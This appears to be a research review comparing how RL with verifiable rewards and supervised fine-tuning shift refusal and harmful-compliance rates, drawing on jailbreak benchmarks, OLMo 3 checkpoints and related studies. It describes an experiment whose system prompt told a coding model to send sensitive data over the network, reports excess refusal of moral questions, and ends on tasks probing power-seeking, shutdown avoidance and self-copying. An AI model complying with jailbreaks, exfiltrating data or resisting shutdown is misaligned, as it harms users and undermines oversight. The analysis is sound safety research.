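| After RLVR | 90.4% | 76.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 95.5% | 81.6% | 13.3% |
| After RLVR | 95.6% | 82.2% | 16.7% |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and AIME is a harder contest with 30 problems a year, so the gains in the last column amount to two more problems solved on MATH500 and one more on AIME. The paper's main text says the training data was GSM8K, but its appendix says it was the training set of MATH, the benchmark from which MATH500 is drawn. The discrepancy matters little here, since scores on both tests stayed within about a point of where they began.

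The large gains in math came from the two SimpleRL-Zoo models, which rose from 64.6% to 78.2% and from 63.6% to 80.2% on MATH500, but both started from models without trained refusals. CodeR1 started from an instruct model, but the paper gives no coding or math scores for it. So none of the six runs had both trained refusals at the start and a large measured gain in the skill being trained. Evidence for the paper's central claim, that RLVR can improve reasoning while keeping guardrails intact, would have to come from a run with both.

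The 32-billion-parameter result is hard to interpret because harmful compliance rose by nearly six points on BeaverTails while accuracy barely changed. Accuracy may be a poor measure of how much training changes the model's other behavior, or the rise could be variation between random seeds that has little to do with learning math.

### A bare prompt before and after

Cho and colleagues gave the starting models and the trained ones the same minimal prompt, which contained the request and then the opening words of a reply, "Let's think step by step". It had no system message and none of the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation. Because the prompt was the same, the change in harmfulness can't come from prompting only the trained models to reason.

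The prompt could still affect the size of the change. Some models in Xie and colleagues' tests complied more without their usual chat format, so Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's starting compliance rate of 14.3% may be higher than users would see. If the model already refused less because that format was missing, training had fewer refusals left to remove.

The same phrase could also exaggerate the effect of training. It opened every reply during RLVR, so the trained models had learned to follow it with a solution, while the instruct models had no such training. Part of the 32-billion-parameter model's rise might therefore appear only with this prompt and not in ordinary chat. Cho and colleagues tested the trained version of that model without the phrase and found that its harmfulness scores changed. They didn't repeat the test on the model it started from, so their results don't separate the effect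 of the prompt from the effect of training.

### Is SFT really that much worse?

Both SFT models in the study, OpenThinker and s1.1, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, as did the largest RLVR run. Comparing them with that run is fairer than comparing the pooled averages, because it involves no base models.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | BeaverTails harmfulness rate | Change in rate, all sets (points) | AIME 2024 |
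|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | – | 13.3% |
| RLVR on math | 15.7% | +4.0 | 16.7% |
| SFT (OpenThinker) | 27.5% | +15.2 | 60.0% |
| SFT (s1.1) | 50.3% | +34.3 | 53.3% |

All three kinds of training made the model more harmful, and SFT increased harmfulness several times as much as RLVR did. But the SFT models also changed far more in ability, solving over half of the AIME problems, while the RLVR model solved one more than before. The SFT models were trained on datasets of written reasoning that the RLVR run never used. They differ from each other by 19 points in harmfulness, more than the 11 points between OpenThinker and the RLVR model, so the choice of SFT data evidently matters a great deal. Because both the data and the amount of learning differ, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to the training method.

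### The same arithmetic problems under both methods

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) offers a better-controlled comparison of the two methods because it uses the same problems for both. It covers four instruct models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen2.5. One of the training tasks was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle whose answers a program can check. The model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target, using the four basic operations and each number only once. For example, it can reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7.

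The GRPO runs went through 10,000 puzzles twice, with five attempts at each puzzle and a KL coefficient of 0.05, which is 50 to 500 times the values that Cho and colleagues used. The SFT runs trained the models on correct puzzle solutions written by a larger Llama model.

Chen and colleagues then measured how much the models had forgotten by testing them on tasks outside the training. For the Countdown runs, these tasks covered general knowledge, instruction following, competition math, and safety (WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest).

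GRPO raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and by 29.2 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Across the four models, average accuracy on the other tasks changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points after GRPO, but fell by between 24 and 36 points after SFT. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to GRPO's use of on-policy data.

The paper reports only this average, not separate figures for the two safety sets, so refusals could have fallen without the average showing it. In the larger Llama model, the average over five tasks rose by 0.5 points. Both safety sets could still have fallen by 4 points if the other three tasks improved by 3.5 points each. But if both had fallen by 25 points, the other three would have had to improve by more than 17 points each, which puzzle training is unlikely to achieve. The Countdown runs are therefore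 good evidence against a large loss of safety under GRPO with a fairly strong KL penalty, but they can't rule out a loss of the size seen in the instruct models in the Qwen2.5 comparison.

The SFT result also needs caution, because SFT damaged much more than refusal. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's chat responses with those of GPT-4, the larger Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons before training, 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown, and none after SFT. The Qwen model fell from 36.5% to 0.4% after SFT. Both models had lost the ability to hold an ordinary conversation. A gentler form of SFT might have compared better with GRPO.

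### Toxicity and bias in released reasoning models

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports much less reassuring results. It compared instruct models with reasoning models made by SFT, distillation and GRPO-style reinforcement learning, and all three groups of reasoning models had become less trustworthy in some respects. In the most striking result, a safety score on harmful requests fell from 80% to 20%.

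That number comes from a harmful-request test that compared instruct models only with distilled ones, so it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning. For the RL group, the paper measures related behaviors: toxic text, agreement with stereotypes, moral judgments, leaks of private data, and answers to questions about events after a model's training. On neutral prompts, the average toxicity score was 17.7 for instruct models and 31.4 for the RL group. Instruct models agreed with a stereotype in 4.9% of responses, and the RL group did in 14.4%.

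The toxicity averages cover different sets of models. The instruct average includes five models, one of them a Llama model, with up to 14 billion parameters, while the RL average includes three models of 1.5 and 4 billion. Matching each RL model with its own baseline gives an even larger rise, from about 9.7 to 31.4. The harder problem is that the RL runs may not have started from those baselines.

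One of the three RL models is DeepScaleR-1.5B, which Kini and colleagues matched with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They also tested a distilled R1 model of the same size, which was not itself trained with reinforcement learning. All figures in the table are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Distilled R1, 1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, neutral system prompt | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
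| Toxicity, system prompt forbids it | 10.5 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral system prompt | 16.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| Stereotyped responses, general jailbreak | 6.0 | 25.0 | 22.8 |
| Refusals to judge a short moral scenario | 0.0 | 49.8 | 46.4 |

DeepScaleR is close to the distilled model and far from the instruct model in every row, as expected if its developers applied RL to the distilled model. In that case, the effect of RL is the difference between the last two columns, which is at most a few points and is an increase in some rows and a decrease in others. The instruct model would not be an ancestor of DeepScaleR, since DeepSeek-AI made its small distilled models from base models.

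DeepCoder-1.5B, trained on code, has a toxicity score of 23.9 on neutral prompts, almost the same as DeepScaleR's. The distilled model scores 23.3 without GRPO, so the two models' shared origin in distillation could explain this match equally well. This weakens Kini and colleagues' argument that the match points to GRPO-style training as the cause of the toxicity, whatever the subject of the problems.

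The other two RL models are Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and Qwen3-4B with thinking turned on. Both have toxicity scores about 27 points higher than Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model they are matched with. These are separate releases or modes from the same developer, not the start and end of one training run. Latif and colleagues found that turning on thinking in Qwen3 can increase unsafe answers without any change in weights, which may explain some of the gap. The paper also describes its RL group as trained with process reward models, learned models that score each step of the reasoning. If that is accurate, the reward did not come only from a program checking final answers.

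Refusal appears in the RL results mainly in the moral-judgment test, where the models had to call an action "wrong" or "not wrong". On ordinary short scenarios, the instruct models refused 0.5% of the time on average and the RL models 15.8%, which Kini and colleagues interpret as excessive caution. Nearly all of the increase comes from DeepScaleR, which refused 46.4% of the time, while the other two RL models refused 0.2% and 0.7% of the time. The distilled model refused slightly more often than DeepScaleR.

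## How fast does compliance change during training?

Few studies of math or code RL report harmful compliance at multiple points in a single run. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They trained five instruct models on contest math for 250 steps and measured throughout how often jailbreak prompts drew a harmful response. With one exception, the rate barely changed. However, their reward did not check whether answers were correct, so the result is limited evidence about RLVR.

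### Flat curves over 250 steps

Khattar and colleagues trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on problems from the AMC, a series of American school math contests. They used GRPO without a KL penalty, so the objective did not penalize the models for moving away from their starting point.

They tested each model on three sets of jailbreak prompts. JailbreakV-28k and WildJailbreak are broad collections, while Llama Artifacts contains prompts that other researchers had tuned to break Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the responses. The table gives the attack success rate (the harmful-compliance rate on jailbreak prompts) before and after training.

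| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27% → 24% | 40% → 34% | 70% → 67% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22% → 21% | 36% → 38% | 76% → 77% |
| Llama-1B | 9% → 7% | 20% → 19% | 0% → 0% |
| Llama-3B | 5% → 4% | 35% → 5% | 4% → 6% |
| Llama-8B | 1% → 1% | 4% → 4% | 90% → 92% |

Eight of the 15 rates fell, four rose and three stayed the same. Apart from Llama-3B's rate on WildJailbreak, none fell by more than six points, and none rose by more than two.

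Compliance also changed little in the intermediate measurements of the two models that Khattar and colleagues describe in detail. Qwen-1.5B started at 22% on JailbreakV-28k and stayed between 21% and 25%. Llama-8B stayed between 0.5% and 2% on the same set and between 2% and 4% on WildJailbreak. Its rate on Llama Artifacts stayed around 92%, but this result is less informative because a rate that high has almost no room to rise.

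These curves rule out a large early spike that later disappeared, which the table could not. A slow drift is still possible, since sampling error could easily hide a change of a point or two. A steady rise of one point per 250 steps would go undetected here, but it would add up to more than 40 points over 10,400 steps, the length of R1-Zero's run.

### Did the training change the models much?

These runs clearly raised math scores, unlike the two math runs from instruct models in Cho and colleagues' comparison. Accuracy on the AMC problems rose from 24.0% to 37.7% for Qwen-1.5B and from 22.0% to 31.5% for Llama-3B. But the models were scored on the same problems they trained on, because this method trains a model on test questions without showing it the answers.

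Khattar and colleagues' runs were small. Their description of the data implies a set of about 83 problems, which a model would go through about 24 times at eight problems per step. With 32 solutions per problem in each update, the total would be 64,000 solutions, roughly 1% of the number in the R1-Zero run. They also used a low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model and leaves the original weights fixed.

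Even so, training this gentle can change attack success substantially. In another experiment, Khattar and colleagues mixed jailbreak prompts into the math problems and trained with the same kind of reward. Attack success on other prompts from the same jailbreak set then fell in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and set. For Qwen-0.5B on Llama Artifacts, it fell from 74% to 0%. An insensitive measure or a learning rate that was too low therefore can't explain the flat curves in the math-only runs. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that RL that rewards harmful answers can also bring models close to full compliance relatively fast, so measures of this kind can register rapid change in either direction.

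### The exception: Llama-3B on WildJailbreak

Khattar and colleagues point out the fall from 35% to 5% but don't explain it. The model's other two rates started at 5% and 4% and had almost no room to fall, so they can't confirm that math training made it more cautious.

The test may be part of the explanation. Llama-1B's starting rate on WildJailbreak is 20% in the math-only experiment but 6% in the one with added jailbreak prompts. On Llama Artifacts it is 0% in one and 18% in the other. These gaps of 14 and 18 points existed before the RL training began, though the two experiments may have used different prompts from each set. Llama-3B starts at 35% in both experiments, so a simple error in its starting figure is less likely. Oddly, its rate fell to 5% when the training data was all math, but only to 16% when the data included WildJailbreak prompts.

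Attack success on WildJailbreak can also fall sharply after training that isn't mainly about safety. In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three reasoning models on 72,000 trick questions, such as whether someone can avoid failing an exam by not taking it. Fewer than 1% of the questions were in a safety-related category, but attack success fell by 11, 18 and 30 points in the three models. Wang and colleagues used a form of distillation, not RLVR, in which each model learned from a frozen copy of itself that could see hints. They suggest that practice at looking past misleading wording helps a model notice a harmful request inside an innocent-looking story.

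The other four models' WildJailbreak rates changed by between −6 and +2 points. Contest math might offer some of the same practice, but if it did, those models should have benefited too.

Another possible explanation, which also applied to Cho and colleagues' math models, is that the model started to treat role-play prompts as math problems and so looked safer without refusing anything. Khattar and colleagues don't report refusals separately, but reading a few dozen of the responses would probably show whether this happened. Until someone checks, the result shows only that a 30-point change can occur within 250 steps of math training, in one run and on one prompt set.

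### Agreement instead of correctness

These runs use test-time reinforcement learning, which needs no answer key. For each problem, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions to the earlier problem of finding the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. Four answer 2, two answer 1 and two answer 4. Because 2 wins the vote, the four solutions that answer 2 each get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The update therefore makes the two correct solutions, which answer 1, less likely. If 1 had been the most common answer, the update would have been the same as in ordinary RLVR.

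The vote therefore resembles a real check more closely when the model is already good at the problems. Before training, only about 6% to 8% of the AMC solutions from Qwen-0.5B, Llama-1B and Llama-8B were correct. The most common answer was probably wrong on most problems, and most of the reward went to wrong solutions. Qwen-1.5B and Llama-3B started above 20%, so their runs approximate RLVR better. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, on a different set of math problems with a vote as the reward, and the vote was right about 77% of the time in the first round.

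Voting also rewards the answer the model already gives most often, so it never rewards a lone dissenting solution, even a correct one. A checker, by contrast, gives the largest advantage to a rare success, which could pull the model toward ways of reasoning it seldom uses. Voting might therefore change a model's general behavior less than RLVR does, in which case flat refusal curves under voting would understate the risk from RLVR.

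The training signal can also run out, because a problem provides none once all its solutions agree. In the first round of Xu and colleagues' run, only about 135 of roughly 250 problems provided any. A model that trains on the same 83 problems two dozen times may be learning from few of them by the end, so the last 100 steps of a flat curve could reflect very little training.

For these reasons, Khattar and colleagues' result is best taken as evidence about what their method shares with RLVR, namely math prompts, on-policy solutions and GRPO updates. These three elements alone did not noticeably raise compliance in 250 steps. The experiment did not test whether adding a reward for correct answers would raise it.

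### Fifty ordinary instructions

Compliance did rise when Khattar and colleagues mixed 50 harmless, non-math requests into the AMC problems. The requests came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ordinary instructions for chat models. Training ran for 350 steps so that each model would still see enough math. The table compares these runs with the math-only runs.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k, change after math only (points) | JailbreakV-28k, with instructions added | AMC accuracy at start | After math only | With instructions added |
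|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | −3 | 27% → 38% | 8.0% | 14.8% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-1.5B | −1 | 22% → 25% | 24.0% | 37.7% | 33.7% |
| Llama-1B | −2 | 9% → 22% | 6.2% | 11.0% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3B | −1 | 4% → 20% | 22.0% | 31.5% | 16.9% |
| Llama-8B | 0 | 1% → 3% | 6.5% | 11.0% | 9.5% |

Attack success rose in all five models, by an average of nine points. It rose 16 points in Llama-3B, or about 4.6 points per 100 steps. The extra 100 steps probably didn't cause the increase, since the math-only rates were flat or falling.

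Khattar and colleagues think the training reinforced compliance itself. They argue that the models earned reward for following instructions and became more willing to follow harmful ones too. This fits the older finding that SFT on harmless instructions can weaken refusals.

In these experiments, the label was the final token of each response, and a response earned reward for ending the way most of the others did. The final token can be the answer in a math solution, but in a poem or a travel plan it is just whatever the text ends with, so the reward didn't measure how well a model followed an instruction.

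GRPO also compares responses only with others to the same prompt. Suppose a model writes 32 travel plans and 12 of them end with the winning token. The update raises the probability of those 12 and lowers that of the other 20. But all 32 comply with the request, and the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the update has almost no net effect on compliance. The proposed explanation requires that a fair number of responses to these harmless requests were refusals or near-refusals that lost the vote, and Khattar and colleagues don't show that this happened.

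General damage to the models is another possible explanation. Llama-3B's math accuracy ended below its starting level and Llama-1B's did not improve, and these two models also had the largest increases in attack success. With no KL penalty, rewarding arbitrary endings could have changed the weights in ways that hurt both math and refusals. Qwen-0.5B fits this explanation less well, since its attack success rose by 11 points while it kept nearly all of its math gain. Giving random rewards on the same 50 prompts would help separate the two explanations.

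The runs with added jailbreak prompts also cast doubt on the broader claim that voting amplifies whatever a model already does. Qwen-1.5B fits the claim, since it complied with 82% of Llama Artifacts prompts before training and 94% after. But Qwen-0.5B went from 74% to 0%. Khattar and colleagues offer a better explanation, which is that refusals can win a vote on final tokens even when they are a minority, because they tend to end in the same stock phrases while harmful answers end in many different ways.

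Another test suggests that rewarding open-ended text by vote caused much of the change. Khattar and colleagues gave zero reward whenever the winning label wasn't a number, which removes the training signal from most non-math prompts. When they used this filter on Qwen-0.5B with JailbreakV-28k prompts in the mix, attack success and math accuracy no longer fell. They don't report the same test for the UltraFeedback prompts. If it gave the same result, the increase in compliance would come from the vote-based reward, and RLVR with a real checker for every prompt would avoid it.

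### Other runs with repeated measurements

Wang and colleagues came close to producing the missing curve. In the same study, they ran GRPO on three reasoning models and tested each before training, every 40 steps, and at the end. Each test included 400 harmful WildJailbreak prompts, 250 XSTest prompts and 1,516 math problems. The runs lasted 141, 282 and 426 steps, which would give curves of 5, 9 and 12 points. But they published results only for the final checkpoints, and every run mixed 3,000 math problems with 6,100 safety examples that rewarded safe answers. Without a math-only run for comparison, even the full curves couldn't show how math training alone affects refusals. Their schedule does show that repeated safety tests of a useful size fit easily into an ordinary GRPO run.

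For code, *The Missing Half* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) plots a related behavior, rather than refusal itself, at every training step. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on programming problems for 60 steps, with a system prompt that told it to send sensitive data over the network. At each step, they measured the share of its training solutions that contained code that did this. They needed no separate test prompts because they used solutions already produced during training.

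When the model was rewarded only for passing the tests, the share of risky solutions dropped rapidly and then settled at a low level above zero. Zhang and colleagues looked at the outputs and found that risky solutions tended to contain only the harmful code and skip the problem. Training suppressed them because they failed the tests and lost reward. The researchers warn that a more capable model could write the harmful code, solve the problem as well, and keep its reward.

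This doesn't carry over to ordinary RLVR, where the training prompts contain no harmful requests and complying with one later doesn't reduce the reward. The behavior also seems to differ from refusal. When Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the same model on harmful answers, which should weaken its refusals, its risk score in later code training went down instead of up.

Adding a second reward for following instructions, including those in the system prompt, reversed the trend, so the share of risky solutions rose during training. This resembles Khattar and colleagues' UltraFeedback result, but the cause is more direct: the system prompt contained the harmful instruction, so the model received the second reward for obeying it.

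Xu and colleagues also tested refusals during repeated rounds of math training, using SFT rather than RL. Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to math problems, and they fine-tuned it on the solutions that agreed with the majority answer, for about 270 updates over three rounds. Three replicates of their refusal test gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 percentage points. The second result was statistically significant by itself, but the other two did not reproduce it. They conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points. An earlier version with 10 prompts had suggested a 10-point drop in refusals, but the drop disappeared when they used 50 prompts.

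With the vote as the reward instead, the model broke down in all three runs on one set of problems. It began repeating itself endlessly after one update in one run, two in another and three in the last. In the run that broke down after two updates, the vote became more accurate and closer to unanimous between the update that damaged the model and the one that completed the breakdown, while the share of test answers cut off by the length limit rose from 47% to 96%. On a curve of harmful compliance that ignored answer coverage, this failure could look like a sudden gain in safety.

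### How quickly SFT on math raises harmfulness

SFT on similar problems gives a sense of how quickly compliance can change during training. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on GSM8K and MATH and measured harmful responses as training went on. They mainly tested a way of preserving refusals by mixing in safety examples written by the model itself, but the runs without those examples are the relevant ones here. The figures below are averages across four sets of harmful prompts, with WildGuard as the judge.

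| Model | Harmful responses at start | After SFT on GSM8K | After SFT on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7% | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.4% | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 37.3% | 50.6% | 43.8% |

Harmful responses increased in all eight cases, by between half a point and 13 points. Fang and colleagues repeated each experiment three times, and the standard deviation between repeats was at most half a point, so most of these increases are probably not due to chance. Training Llama 3 on GSM8K increased its harmful responses more than three times as much as training it on MATH.

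Nearly 90% of the increase in harmful responses came before the halfway point of training, at least in the one curve with reported numbers. As Llama 3 trained on GSM8K, its rate of harmful responses on WildJailbreak rose from 10.5% at the start to 21.5% at step 3,000 and 22.9% at step 7,000. A "step" here is probably a single training example, since the dataset had 7,168 of them. If so, the rate rose by about 0.37 points per 100 examples up to step 3,000 and by about 0.035 points per 100 after that.

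Khattar and colleagues trained the same model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with RL, and its compliance rate on WildJailbreak never exceeded 4% in 250 steps. That run used around 64,000 of the model's own solutions, about nine times the number of written solutions in the SFT run. This is consistent with the idea that on-policy training disturbs refusals less. But Fang and colleagues used a learning rate up to four times as high, and the two studies used different judges and started from different measured compliance rates. Each solution also provides less information in RL, where the model learns only whether its answer won the vote, than in SFT, where it learns to reproduce every token.

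The gap between SFT and RLVR can be much smaller. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT on GSM8K raised harmful responses by about 4.5 points in one study, while RLVR on math raised them by 2.3 points in Cho and colleagues' study. The two studies used different prompts and judges, which could easily account for a difference of about two points.

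## Does the change level off in longer runs?

Refusal rates can change far more late in a run than early. During reinforcement learning (RL), the largest OLMo 3 reasoning model's refusal rate on one set of harmful jailbreak prompts rose from 17.5% at the start to 25.6% after 750 steps and 71.7% after 2,300. A flat curve over 250 steps, like most of those that Khattar and colleagues measured, is therefore weak evidence about what happens by step 2,000. However, only about half of the OLMo 3 run's training prompts were math or code, so it isn't a pure case of RL with verifiable rewards on those subjects.

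### What OLMo 3 makes possible

The Allen Institute for AI published OLMo 3 checkpoints from every stage of training, including many from the middle of RL, so anyone can give the same harmful requests to one model at each checkpoint. The 7-billion-parameter Think model had 1,400 steps of RL and the 32-billion-parameter one had 750. The developers later continued training the larger model to 2,300 steps and released the result as OLMo 3.1 Think. They stopped because they lacked computing power, though the model's scores were still improving. The full run used about 2.4 million graded responses, a little under half as many as R1-Zero's.

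The RL data for both Think models, as *Olmo 3* lists them, consist of 104,869 prompts:

| Type of prompt | Number | Share | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 30,186 | 29% | Program compares the answer with a stored one |
| Code | 23,110 | 22% | Program runs test cases |
| Instructions with checkable constraints | 30,186 | 29% | Program checks the constraints |
| General chat | 21,387 | 20% | Qwen3 32B scores the response from 0 to 1 |

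The chat prompts could have taught refusal directly. A third of them come from the SFT data of Tulu 3, an earlier project whose training prompts included harmful requests. *Olmo 3* doesn't say whether the developers removed those requests before RL. If some remained, their reference answers were probably refusals, and the judge would have rewarded the model for refusing. The judge's instructions mention helpfulness, accuracy and creativity but not safety, so any such effect would have come through the reference answers.

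Chat prompts in the training mix may also preserve behavior that math and code training would otherwise damage. When the developers ran RL on instruction-following data alone, the model's chat quality fell as its instruction-following scores rose. Training on the full mix avoided this. A stable refusal rate in a Think run would therefore not show that math and code training alone leaves refusals intact.

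The developers left out the KL penalty, so nothing in the objective held these models near their starting point. The 7-billion-parameter model diverged gradually from its starting distribution over the run.

### Refusals over 2,300 steps

The developers ran the same safety tests on each released stage. RL started from the DPO model, so the larger Think model's scores are three points on one curve. All figures are percentages except the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 100.

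| Test | DPO (step 0) | Step 750 | Step 2,300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts refused | 17.5 | 25.6 | 71.7 |
| "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks refused | 15.6 | 20.2 | 54.7 |
| TrustLLM jailbreaks refused | 69.6 | 73.3 | 86.4 |
| HarmBench, safe responses | 69.7 | 73.5 | 89.7 |
| StrongREJECT with jailbreaks, safety score | 77.2 | 80.8 | 90.5 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 99.6 | 99.7 | 92.3 |

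On WildJailbreak, refusal of harmful prompts rose by 1.1 percentage points per 100 steps up to step 750 and by 3.0 points per 100 steps after that. The other four measures of safety also rose faster after step 750. The same change in log-odds moves a rate by more percentage points near 50% than near 0, which could exaggerate the speed-up, but WildJailbreak refusal still rose twice as fast after step 750 when measured in log-odds. The test has 2,000 harmful prompts and the scores average three runs, so sampling error is not a concern for changes this large.

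Three data points can't show when the later rise happened. Refusals might have climbed steadily for 1,550 steps, or jumped within 300 and then stayed level. The developers don't explain the rise. In their summary of the longer run, they report gains in math, reasoning and instruction following and describe most other benchmarks as largely unchanged, although the average safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6.

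Missing answers are unlikely to explain the rise in refusals. If more of the later responses ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, and the classifier labeled these as refusals, then measured refusals should also have risen on harmless prompts in the same style. But the model still answered 92.3% of those prompts. If the classifier instead labeled missing answers as compliance, they would have hidden part of the rise.

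Most of the change also seems to be specific to harmful requests. Refusal of harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose from 0.3% to 7.7%, which is a real drawback, but the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts widened from about 25 points to 64. In Heimann and Jacob's SFT experiment, both rates fell together and the gap barely changed.

The smaller Think model's refusal of harmful WildJailbreak prompts rose much less, from 27.5% to 39.0% over 1,400 steps. But each of its steps used half as many responses as the larger model's, so its whole run used about 717,000 graded responses, close to the 768,000 in the larger model's first 750 steps. Over these similar amounts of training, refusal rose 11.5 points in the smaller model and 8.1 points in the larger one. The larger model's steep rise came after those 750 steps, beyond the amount of training the smaller model received.

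### A run in which refusals fell

The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers without reasoning first, became somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks during 450 steps of RL. Its refusal rate fell from 82.9% to 75.2% on the "Do Anything Now" prompts, from 85.2% to 79.2% on TrustLLM and from 72.5% to 69.1% on WildJailbreak. Each drop is slightly larger than its margin of error, even if we treat the results before and after RL as separate samples. The rate of safe responses on HarmBench, which mostly contains harmful requests without a jailbreak, barely changed (94.3% to 94.9%). These comparisons assume that the final model was trained from the published DPO model, but the developers ran RL from two DPO candidates.

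Math and code made up 49% of the Instruct model's RL prompts, almost the same share as for the Think models, so the broad mix of data doesn't determine whether refusal rises or falls. The refusal rate before RL may matter more. This Instruct model already refused most jailbreaks, so its rate had more room to fall than those of the Think models, which started low and had more room to rise. The 32-billion-parameter Instruct model started in between, at 51.5% on WildJailbreak, and rose to 60.5%.

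The smaller Instruct model has only two measurements, so we can't tell whether its decline in refusal levels off. If its refusal of the "Do Anything Now" prompts kept falling at the same speed, 1.7 percentage points per 100 steps, it would reach about 44% by step 2,300. Such extrapolation is unreliable, though. For the larger Think model, a forecast from the first 750 steps would have put the WildJailbreak rate at 42%, but the actual rate was 71.7%.

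### Direct requests at each stage

Latif and colleagues tested twelve 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 checkpoints, mostly on direct harmful requests rather than jailbreaks. They generated one response to each request at temperature zero. Five of the twelve checkpoints are RL-Zero models, which are discussed later in this section. The table covers the base model and the first and last stages of each main branch, and shows the share of final answers that their judge rated unsafe.

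| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after RL | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9% | 9.8% |

DPO, which comes between SFT and RL, raised the unsafe rate in both branches. RL then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The Think model's rate must therefore have fallen during RL by more than the 1.3 points between its SFT and RL rows, because RL started from a rate above the 8.9% measured after SFT.

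Over DPO and RL combined, the Think model shows no clear change. Its rate fell by 1.3 points on SORRY-Bench and rose by 1.5 on AILuminate, with margins of error of about 3.7 and 2.8 points. The Instruct model's rate doubled on AILuminate, well outside the margin of error, though DPO may account for much of that. On SORRY-Bench its rate rose by 0.9 points, well within the margin of error of about 2.4 points.

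The developers' own tests differ from these on the effect of DPO. In *Olmo 3*, DPO raised the smaller Think model's rate of safe responses on HarmBench from 67.8% to 72.7%. The prompts, judges and sampling settings all differ, and any of these could explain the discrepancy. DPO could plausibly have weakened refusals here, because the preferred responses in its training pairs came from Qwen3 32B, which refused only 12.6% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts. About 6% of the prompts in the larger model's DPO data came from safety datasets, so some of the preferred responses may have been harmful.

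Harmful compliance fell on both SORRY-Bench and the jailbreak sets during the RL stage of the smaller Think model. The results also varied greatly with the choice of requests. The finished model gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of SORRY-Bench requests, but it failed to refuse 61% of the harmful prompts in WildJailbreak.

### Long runs on math or code alone

OLMo 3 also includes five RL-Zero models, made by applying RL directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model. Four were trained on math, code, instruction following and general chat respectively, and the fifth on a mix. The math run is closer to pure RLVR than the Think runs, and longer than most. It lasted 2,000 steps, or nearly five passes through its 13,314 problems.

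These models skipped the SFT stage, in which the smaller Think model trained on about 90,000 safety examples, so they had no trained refusals to lose. The right comparison for them is the base model's 39.0% on SORRY-Bench, not the Think model's 8.9%.

| RL-Zero model | Unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|
| Instruction following | 10.3% |
| Mix | 20.2% |
| Code | 25.7% |
| Math | 35.1% |
| General chat | 55.7% |

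The code model's rate is 13 points below the base model's, about twice the margin of error. The math model's rate doesn't clearly differ from the base model's on either prompt set. Neither run gives any sign that long training on checkable problems makes a base model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The spread in the table makes it hard to draw further conclusions. A model trained only to follow formatting rules and similar constraints scored within two points of the Think model after SFT, without seeing any safety examples. It probably didn't learn to refuse, since this judge also rates a model as safe when it satisfies constraints but says little of use. The chat model, which learned to write responses that a judge scores highly, was much less safe than the base model. These differences may reflect how useful the answers are more than how cautious the models are.

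Another reason for doubt is that Latif and colleagues limited the RL-Zero models to 4,096 tokens per response in testing, compared with 16,384 in training. If the math model tends to reason at length about a harmful request, the limit could have cut off some responses before they became harmful. Retesting this model and the base model with a longer limit would show whether that happened.

### A related behavior at sixteen checkpoints

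The most detailed curve from a long OLMo 3 run measures power-seeking rather than refusal. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* follows the 7-billion-parameter Think model through 16 checkpoints, using 76 tasks about power-seeking and deception. In one task, an AI system organizing a climate conference learns that influential skeptics plan to attend and is asked whether it would consider subtle ways to manage them. Others cover avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying and hiding unwanted behavior. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as power-seeking.

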